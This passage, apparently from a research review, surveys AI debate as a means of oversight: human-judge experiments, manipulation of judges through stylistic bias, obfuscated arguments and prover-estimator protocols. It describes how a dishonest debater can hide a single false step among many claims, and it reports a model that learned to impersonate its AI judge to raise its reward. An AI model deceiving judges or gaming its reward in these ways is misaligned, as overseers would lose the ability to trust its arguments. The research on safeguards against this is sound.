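The Rootclaim debate had no agreed answer, so nobody could say whether the judges were right. Researchers have also tested AI debaters on questions with known answers. In the two largest recent experiments of this kind, debate made human judges more accurate, though many still chose the wrong answer. In another, changes of style moved judges towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

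### From 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns about long reading passages didn't help people answer hard questions. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with debates between people who had read a story that the judges hadn't. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters could also help judges who hadn't read the story, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. That same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI models as judges and found that debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold.

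### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked all 121 claims against scientific articles.

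In each debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, using sources that the researchers supplied. The judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued alone. The researchers collected 448 judgments of each kind:

| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
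| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 percentage points. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. The gap for sceptics was 5 points and could be due to chance. Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had reached up to 88% accuracy on reading comprehension, perhaps because few people have opinions about a story they haven't read.

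We can use the published figures to estimate truth advantage, the gap between an AI's win rates when arguing for the true and the false answer. Judges ended up agreeing with a consultant 84% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 63% of the time when it argued for the false one. This 21-point gap is no larger than the 23 points by which judges favoured the truth before the consultant spoke. In debate, the gap grew from 26 points before the debate to 40 afterwards, and debaters arguing for the false answer lost 70% of the time.

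Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). If we treat the confidence ratings as probabilities, someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Judges in both conditions were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. When two AI models classified the arguments about COVID-19, both detected conflicting evidence as a strategy in 67% of the debates, and rarely detected emotional appeals. Some of that evidence was probably statistical, but the experiment didn't separate arguments with figures from those without.

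### False beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. For each development, they recruited roughly equal numbers of people whose general beliefs about it were right and wrong. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to accept a false statement about how the United States regulated them.

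The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. They knew more than the judges but had no hidden text to draw on. Each judge chose a statement, read a finished debate about it, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but their confidence increased.

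The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, in which correct answers rose from 38 to 53. These judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, so if a debate had merely convinced them to abandon their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. The final gap between debate and consultancy was about 9 points, which could be due to chance in groups this small. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it made people reliable judges.

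After the debate, another group answered a different question about the same development. For example, someone might read about airline regulation and then answer a question about a crash. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which suggests the correction may carry over to related questions, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

We can't assume that AI judges respond as people do. In the same paper, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this wasn't statistically significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the AI judge was above a certain level of ability. Some of the judges that failed to improve summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it. A human judge who copies a debater's final probability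 without examining the steps would have a similar problem.

### Votes and confidence

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers they had already collected to test whether groups did better than individuals. A simple majority vote was right 43% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 46% before debate and 65.3% after it, the highest in the human experiments. If there were 72 groups, as the percentages suggest, weighting the votes produced only two more correct decisions after debate.

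Voting helps if judges are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If three judges each have an independent 58% chance of being right, their majority is right about 62% of the time. If each has only a 42% chance, the majority is right about 38% of the time. Voting could therefore correct occasional misreadings of a likelihood ratio, but it would make a wrong verdict more likely if most of the judges were misled by an inflated ratio.

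Discussion did little to improve judges' accuracy. Groups of people who talked after reading a debate were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance.

Judges' confidence was a more useful sign of whether they were right. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61% of the judgments made just after a debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% confidence brought accuracy to 75%, but left only 28% of the judgments. Someone using human verdicts to train an AI could keep the confident ones and send the other questions to more judges. People who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more from it than the rest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

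### Changes of style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether a debater can win through style. Each of the 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned a bonus for choosing correctly. The researchers used 68 debates about four stories. They left four debates unaltered and changed one side's arguments in the other 64 to exploit one of four cognitive biases. The altered side was correct in half of those 64 debates.

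Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when its arguments were the altered ones, and 49.7% of the time when the other side's were. Half of this difference is the average benefit of being the altered side, 8.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Estimates for the separate biases were similar, but none was statistically significant:

| Bias | Shift towards the altered side | 95% interval |
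|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on an early fact | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooking fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Trust in technical language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Preference for longer arguments | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Between 72 and 76 people judged debates of each type, too few to say which biases mattered. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so judges who found them more convincing weren't necessarily making a mistake.

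In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, altering a side's arguments multiplied the odds that a judge would choose that side by about 1.44. This would raise a 50% chance of winning to 59%, but a 90% chance only to 93%, so style matters most in close debates. The debates in this study were close, since judges were right only 52% of the time overall.

According to the published figures, judges were right just over 51% of the time in both the altered and the unaltered debates. The alterations seem to have moved judges toward the right answer about as often as away from it. Training a debater to win would still have taught it these styles, without making the judge more accurate. The comparison is rough because only 72 people judged the unaltered debates.

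Those 72 people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, slightly more often than people did when the first speaker's arguments were altered. Almost all of the observed change therefore came from altering the second speaker's arguments. This may be chance, but it leaves unclear whether the benefit is equally large for both speakers.

The size of the shift also depends on how Liu and colleagues chose the debates. Before recruiting people, they showed each altered debate to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they wrote a new version. An arbitrary change of style would probably have less effect. But training also selects for whatever persuades the judge, and it can go on much longer than the researchers' search did.

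Liu and colleagues chose the styles themselves, so they didn't test whether debaters would discover them. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker AI as its only judge. The model learned tricks such as impersonating the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. Debate training kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap with a model trained on the correct answers.

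The detective debates also gave the opponent no chance to respond to the altered arguments, which is the main protection debate is supposed to offer. The researchers altered one side's arguments but left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a new fallacy or translated the technical language into plain words. An opponent who could respond might have reduced the 8.6 points, or might have wasted its limited time on style.

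### Who resisted the altered arguments

After giving a verdict, participants said whether they had noticed bias in the arguments and which side had shown more of it. Only 30% of those who read altered debates identified the altered side. These participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit. Noticing the bias may have made them less likely to choose the altered side, though people who had just rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

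Of the participants who read altered debates and explained their decisions, eight relied mainly on inconsistencies in a story or testimony. Two of these eight chose the altered side, compared with 119 of the other 188. This fits the idea that checking for contradictions makes a judge harder to manipulate. But all eight had read the easiest of the four stories, and they are too few to support a firm conclusion.

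Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But most of the judges who relied on physical evidence had read the two easiest stories. They also chose the altered side 69% of the time, so attention to physical evidence doesn't seem to have kept style from influencing them. Experience judging debates didn't reliably help either.

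Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The choice of suspects may explain the difference, because for each story Liu and colleagues had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original most often thought guilty. Confidence may mostly reflect how convincing a case looks, so it is useful only when convincing cases tend to be true.

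Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but it could be due to the stories. They never changed the order within a story, and the true side spoke first in both of the stories that people found easiest.

### Confirmation bias

People who check an AI's work often see its answer first and may expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects their judgment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports what a person already believes and to give it more weight.

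In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a probability before and after talking to an AI model, which they knew was right most of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate.

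After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time. They could have scored 75% by accepting the answers the model gave when asked directly. Reading both arguments made no reliable difference to overall accuracy, but it helped people when the model's answer was wrong. That benefit matters for oversight, where the main purpose is to catch an AI's mistakes.

People who had read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. Their average change in log-odds corresponds to an effective likelihood ratio of about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. If we know only that an adviser is right 75% of the time on questions with two answers, we should give its answer a ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3. On average, then, seeing both sides brought people close to the right amount of trust. But their probabilities had a slightly worse Brier score overall, so some of them probably trusted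 the model far too much or too little.

In the second study, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, mostly on the same subjects. For each question, they read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also scored 73%.

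Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even ones that didn't settle the question.

A judge checking a probability chain could make the same mistake. Suppose a debater offers likelihood ratios of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 50, and only the last is false. The judge confirms the first four and concludes that the debater is careful. But those four multiply to 36, and the 50 raises the product to 1,800. If the true value of the last ratio is 0.01, the evidence favours the other side by almost 3 to 1. An opponent could point the judge to the 50, which nobody did for the people researching GPT-4's answers.

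Recchia and colleagues also question how much we can conclude from comparisons with a consultant that is wrong half the time. They knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method made human judges more accurate than they were after hearing a modern AI argue for the answer it chose.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied whether AI debaters state numbers while keeping the rest of their case the same. The results for technical language are perhaps the closest, because a judge may treat an unfamiliar ratio as a sign of expertise. But those results are compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to an 18-point gain. A likelihood ratio also differs from uninformative technical language because it states how strong the evidence is and gives the opponent something to dispute.

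The anchoring result involved a fact from the story, not a number, so we can't infer from it that a judge who hears "87%" early in a debate will stay close to that figure. Juror studies tested numbers directly, but usually with one expert and no opponent offering a competing figure.

The COVID-19 and technology experiments show that AI debaters can help people without probability chains. An experiment on numbers would therefore have to compare debates that use them with verbal debates, not just with a consultant or no help. It could use four versions of each debate, in which both sides use words, both use numbers, only the true side uses numbers, or only the false side does. The debaters would need to write new responses in each version, so that an opponent could challenge a bad ratio.

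An experiment should mainly test whether numbers help the true side more than the false side, because equal gains would leave the true side's advantage unchanged. It should also compare accurate numbers with inaccurate ones, since judges might benefit from ratios based on good records but do worse with ratios that a debater chose in order to win.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time when both sides use words. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% when both use numbers, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of these two conditions, with one judgment per person. Detecting a rise to 70% would take about 350 in each. Carro and colleagues had 507 people across five conditions, so even if one condition had used numbers, they would probably have missed a 5-point difference.

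## Can the debate rules check the numbers for the judge?

In the experiments described so far, the human judge had to weigh each side's whole case. Some researchers have designed rules that make the debaters test each other's numbers, so the judge only has to settle one small claim at the end. In theory, such rules work well for arguments that can survive a few mistakes, but badly for long conjunctive chains, where one false step is enough to ruin the conclusion.

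### Challenging one number at a time

In a simple version, one debater works through a calculation and states a probability for each step, given the results of the earlier ones. The opponent can accept or challenge each probability. A challenge ends the debate, and the judge checks only the challenged probability. Whoever was right about it wins. If the opponent never challenges, the first debater wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a protocol of this kind, which lets a judge oversee calculations far too long for the judge to repeat.

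In the dispute about the crashed online service, the judge would then check only the ratio that the opponent challenged, and wouldn't have to multiply anything. But this helps only if the opponent knows which number is wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one couldn't say which step was wrong.

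For example, suppose a dishonest debater says that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. The dishonest debater divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into 1,000 intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime must be in one of the intervals. The honest debater knows this but can't say which interval it is. If the judge picks a claim at random, it has a 99.9% chance of being true. The dishonest debater can also split every interval into 1,000 smaller ones, which leaves a random check with a one-in-a-million chance of finding the factor.

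Barnes and Christiano thought that an honest debater might be able to deal with this particular trick, by explaining to the judge that factoring is a much harder problem than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by a general recipe that works on ordinary subjects. Suppose the software update didn't cause the crash. The debater who blames it picks something that neither side can settle, such as whether the server ran out of memory, and makes two claims:

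- The server ran out of memory.
- If the server ran out of memory, the update caused the crash.

Together, these two claims imply that the update caused the crash. Since it didn't, exactly one of them is false (counting an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, as logicians do). The opponent can only give each claim a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater can then split both claims in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false.

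Stating probabilities can make the honest side look weak here, because it has to concede that each of the 1,024 claims is more than 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who multiplied these probabilities as if they were independent would give the whole argument a 37% chance of being right, although it is certainly wrong. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, debaters should condition each probability on the earlier claims. For the two claims about memory, the honest debater would then say 50% for the first and, if that one is true, 0% for the second. The product is correctly zero, but the judge still has only the debater's word for the 0%.

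Honest arguments can be long too, so rejecting every long argument wouldn't solve the problem. In the physics debates, debaters had written out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step they check is correct, while one debater says a flaw is improbable and the other says it is probable.

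### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol in which nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, says how probable each claim is. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is right.
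2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, taking account of the ones before it.
4. The rules compare the estimator's earlier probability with the one its new numbers imply. If the earlier one was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points from the estimator. If it was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses points.
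5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. When a claim is small enough, a person decides whether it is true, and the rules score the estimator's probability against that decision.

The number of points at stake grows from round to round, so that lying early and telling the truth later doesn't pay.

Suppose the update did cause the crash, and the prover says so. It cites five records and proposes that the update is to blame if at least three of them implicate it. All five do. The stakes are 9 points for the opening answer, 15 for the consistency check and 25 for the human's decision. For its opening answer, the prover earns on average 9 points times the probability the estimator assigns to that answer. An honest estimator assigns 100%, so the prover gets 9 points and nothing more.

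A dishonest estimator might say 30%, which cuts the opening reward to 2.7 points. It then has to give probabilities for the five records. If it gives these truthfully, they imply 100%, which is 70 percentage points above its first estimate. The prover had said 30% was too low, so it gains 0.7 × 15, or 10.5 points.

To avoid contradicting itself, the estimator has to claim a 70% chance that at least three records don't implicate the update. Its errors are smallest if it says that exactly three don't in those cases, with every set of three equally likely. That gives each record a 58% chance of implicating the update. The prover picks any record and says that 58% is too low. A person reads the record and sees that it does implicate the update, so the estimator was off by 42 percentage points and again loses 0.42 × 25 = 10.5 points. Either way, the prover ends up with 13.2 points instead of 9,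 and the estimator would have done better to be honest.

The person in this example read one record and didn't have to multiply probabilities or choose a prior, tasks that jurors find difficult. Someone still has to confirm that three records out of five would be enough to blame the update, because a bad rule for combining the subclaims could leave out other possible causes.

### Spreading the doubt

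Now suppose that the prover is dishonest and splits a false claim into q subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Neither AI can tell which. The estimator says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1/q chance of being the false one. Together, these imply that the main claim has no chance of being true, which matches the estimator's original answer, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check.

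The prover then has to choose a subclaim, and says that the estimator's probability for it is too low. If the subclaim is true, the estimator was wrong by only 1/q. If it is the false one, the prover loses 1 − 1/q. As a share of the final stake, its average gain is:

(1 − 1/q) × 1/q − 1/q × (1 − 1/q) = 0

With 1,000 subclaims, the prover gains 0.1% of the stake 999 times out of 1,000 and loses 99.9% of it once. Hiding the flaw among more subclaims doesn't help the prover, because the estimator's error on each true subclaim shrinks at the same rate as the chance of landing on the flawed one.

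A prover that knew where the flaw was could avoid it and make a small gain every time. In a reply under the post, Irving said the protocol therefore needs the two AIs to be similar, so that the estimator knows what the prover knows. A much stronger prover might be able to steer through its argument in ways the estimator couldn't defend against.

### The two guarantees

Brown-Cohen and Irving's result has two halves. Let d be the number of rounds in which the prover splits a claim, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the stability of its argument, which measures how much small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion. Lower values of ρ are better. If the final stake is 1, completeness guarantees that an honest prover who can answer every subclaim correctly gets:

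average reward ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

This holds whatever the estimator does. In the example with five records, ρ is 5/3 and d is 1, so the guaranteed reward is 9/25, or 9 points out of a final stake of 25.

Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can get. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds it to:

average reward < P(the prover's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here η (eta) is a margin that the estimator can shrink with more computation. A prover that answers one question in five wrongly can therefore expect at most about 80% of the reward an honest prover is guaranteed. Training for reward should favour honest answers if it works as the theory assumes.

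The soundness result doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover can't earn a high reward with an unstable argument. However, the guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each debate. The result also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and training may not find it. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly finding ways the prover could distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, and correcting them. Each correction uses the right answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter most.

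The estimator's workload is another obstacle. The construction needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, so q subclaims require 2^q probabilities. That is 32 for five subclaims, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The theorem's limit on the estimator's size grows even faster, roughly as 2^(3q), so each additional subclaim multiplies it by at least eight. The prover therefore has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

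### Stability and the cost of conjunctive chains

Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most e. If its probability for the main claim can then be wrong by at most ρ × e, the argument has a stability of ρ or better. In the example with five records, errors of 42 points in the subclaims were enough to hide an error of 70 points in the main claim, so ρ is at least 70/42, or 5/3.

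*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If the AI says that two thirds of the papers do, and the assumption is unjustified, it must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from those it listed as supportive then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the mistake, and the stability is 4. But if the AI says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and the stability is 50.

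A conjunctive chain is always in the worse position. Suppose that q claims must all be true, and they are, but the estimator gives each one a chance e of being false. The chance that at least one is false is greatest if no two are ever false together, because the individual chances then simply add up:

P(at least one false) = e + e + … + e = qe

The error in the conclusion can therefore be q times the error in each part, so the stability is q. If an estimator gives each of ten true claims a 2% chance of being false, it can defend a 20% chance that the conclusion is false. A human judge would have trouble seeing that 2% was too high for any of them.

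This matters because an honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks with every increase in ρ. If each claim depends on ten others and the prover splits claims three times, the reward is 1/10⁴ of the final stake. The difference between honest and dishonest provers is also tiny, and training needs roughly ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal. The table shows this number for three rounds of splitting, next to the number of small claims in the full argument:

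| What the conclusion needs at each split | Stability | Small claims in total | Debates needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three records out of five, when all five are good | 5/3 | 125 | 5 |
| Ten claims out of ten | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A majority of 99 papers, when 66 are good | About 4 | 970,299 | 60 |
| A majority of 99 papers, when 50 are good | 50 | 970,299 | 125,000 |

The two rows with 99 papers show what stability alone would allow, since no estimator could handle 2⁹⁹ combinations. The conjunctive chain takes as many debates as it has steps, so debate is no quicker than checking every step. Splitting the chain differently doesn't help. If the prover halves 1,024 steps ten times, the stability is only 2 in each round, but over ten rounds that multiplies to 2¹⁰, which is 1,024 again.

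Barnes made a similar objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She pointed out that their original definition, which required the error in the whole to be smaller than the largest error in the parts, would exclude every argument in which errors accumulate. The corrected version of July 2026 lets errors grow by a factor of ρ. This makes conjunctive chains harder to use instead of forbidding them, but for a long chain the difference hardly matters.

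She also didn't think the protocol solved the physics examples that had first revealed the problem. She had wanted to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a rule that rewards neither doesn't do that. An honest prover who knows the right answer but can defend it only with a long proof still gets almost nothing. This may be acceptable in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but it is a greater loss in subjects where each step needs human judgment.

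### Independent evidence

A prover can make its argument more stable by adding independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever the small claims at the bottom have enough independent support. They use an old method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, in which several parts do the same job and the majority decides. If three witnesses are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time.

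If all three witnesses got their information from the same error log, though, the majority is still right only 90% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open the question of whether a person can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. The trials of the Collinses and of Sally Clark suggest that people often can't, at least without help from an opponent. Under the protocol, the judge no longer has to multiply the numbers, but someone still has to know whether the pieces of evidence overlap.

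Barnes thought honest debaters in the physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and might have found more stable arguments by looking for independent evidence. Nobody knows how often such arguments exist. In the same discussion, Pfau suggested testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. An honest debater would have to argue from a sense of which proof is natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

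### A protocol without probabilities

Li and colleagues later found that the estimator's probabilities aren't necessary. In their protocol, the first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true and which are false. The second debater calculates the argument's stability. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one.

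If the original answer is wrong, each debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing it. With a stability of 4 (ρ = 4) and one round of splitting (d = 1), that is 1 in 4, and the chance that at least one of ten debates exposes the mistake is at least 94%. The second debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is, or even how probable each subclaim is. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does.

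The new protocol doesn't solve the problem with conjunctive chains. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can consult people only by asking them questions needs about ρᵈ human answers. For a chain of 1,000 steps that each raise a different question, being right 90% of the time takes at least 800 answers. This holds even if the second debater is honest and the judge can see the whole argument. No way of assigning probabilities to the steps could get around this limit unless researchers knew more about how human judgment works.

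### When people make the same mistake every time

All of these protocols treat the final human answer as correct. Random slips do limited harm because they tend to average out over many debates, but systematic errors are worse. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined people who always rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. The prover could exploit this bias because it writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. An estimator that gave accurate estimates would lose points for disagreeing with the human, and one that predicted the human's answers might have to give inconsistent ones. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. A quicker way of reaching the human answer can't correct that answer if people would still get it wrong after judging every small claim in the argument.

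Jurors' mistakes with statistics are a plausible example. Suppose the last small claim contains the prosecutor's fallacy and the human judge accepts it, as most people who had heard a likelihood ratio did in Thompson and Newman's experiment. The rules will then penalize an estimator that correctly doubts the claim, and training will teach both AIs the fallacy.

In a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Irving proposed a partial defence. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debater trying to refute a claim may then overrule the human's answers to up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the other debater could win only with an argument that would hold up under any set of errors of that size.

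It is hard to decide which questions to count. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If debaters learned to steer towards that 1%, the human's answers could be wrong in most debates. A commenter raised the opposite worry, that every question relevant to a particular dispute might fit within the 1%. The debater could then overrule the human's answers to all of them, and a true claim would be impossible to defend.

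Choosing ε is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. A reply under the post suggests having teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions to find out how often people are wrong. It also suggests raising ε until the debates stop being useful and then lowering it slightly, though, as the reply notes, this would base the limit on what is practical rather than what is safe. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate conditions for debate to work.

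### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate. They used small versions of Meta's Llama, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and questions about long reading passages. Larger AI models took the place of the human judge. They used the Brier score to train the estimator to state accurate probabilities, and rewarded the prover for exposing inaccurate ones and reaching correct answers.

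Neither model learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though it could see the passage. The prover's subclaims also drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support.

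Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, not just to scale. Their experiment can't really separate the two explanations. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, the AI judges' verdicts were noisy, and the smallest prover received at most about 20 updates, which gave it little chance to respond to its incentives. Training the estimator directly on the judge's answers also departs from the original rules, under which the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

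Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation, and their debates were too short to include the deep arguments in which flaws are hardest to find. We therefore don't know whether spreading doubt over subclaims works in practice. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues was more successful, but it used a critic instead of an estimator. Its judge was also an AI, so neither experiment tested whether people can reliably judge the final small claim.

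## Which aids help people reason with probabilities?

Debate rules can narrow a dispute to one small claim, but a person still has to judge it. In an ordinary debate, the judge has to weigh every number the debaters state. Researchers have tested several ways to help people weigh such numbers, mostly for jurors, students and intelligence analysts. Short explanations and conversion charts have made little difference. Stating probabilities as simple counts and using software to do the arithmetic have helped more, but mainly with calculation, so a judge can still multiply a debater's ratios correctly without knowing whether they are true.

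### Explaining the likelihood ratio

Thompson and colleagues tested whether having an expert explain what a likelihood ratio means helps people. Participants watched videos of an expert testifying about a voice recording. The expert gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000 and, for some participants, explained how to combine it with prior odds.

Of the 232 people who heard the explanation, 7 (3.0%) updated correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 (0.7%) who didn't hear it. The prosecutor's fallacy was made by 13% of people who heard the explanation and 17% of those who didn't. Both differences could be due to chance. Even if the explanation did help people update correctly, about 97% of those who heard it still didn't.

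A better explanation might help more. The one tested used a ratio of 4 as its example, so participants had to apply the method to a different number. Its first example also started from even odds, which may have taught some people the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues recommend using the ratio from the case itself and avoiding even odds. In the dispute about the crashed online service, the judge would see how a ratio of 5 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 5 to 9, rather than how it turns 1 to 1 into 5 to 1.

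### Conversion charts

Nance and Morris gave people from jury pools charts for converting prior probabilities into posterior ones, similar to the table Finkelstein and Fairley proposed. In their 2002 study, the chart didn't bring people closer to the expert's ratio of 25. The median effective ratio was between 4.1 and 5.4 with the chart and between 4.5 and 9 without it. In their 2005 study, the expert's ratio was much larger, and the median was 7 with or without the chart.

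The charts may have hidden the rule they were meant to show. Nance, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Presenting Forensic Data*, give three rows of the chart for a ratio of 25. The last two columns below convert them to odds:

| Prior probability | Posterior probability | Prior odds | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 1 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 75% | 98.7% | 3 to 1 | 75 to 1 |
| 95% | 99.8% | 19 to 1 | 475 to 1 |

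The same evidence raises the probability by 46 percentage points in the first row and by about 5 in the last, but it multiplies the odds by 25 in every row. Morrison and colleagues therefore recommend charts that use odds.

Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, describe their results more favourably than the review does. They conclude that some ways of presenting and explaining a match probability reduce how much jurors undervalue the evidence, without encouraging fallacies. The two accounts may be compatible, because the review compares a ratio with and without a chart, while Nance and Morris compare a wider range of presentations.

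In Nance and colleagues' results for a ratio of 25, how much the ratio and the chart seem to help depends on the comparison group. People who heard how often a coincidental match would happen put the probability of guilt at 48% on average. Those who also got the ratio and the chart said 64%, closer to the roughly 90% that Bayes' rule gives. But people who heard only that the samples matched, with no statistics, said 60%.

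### An examiner's record

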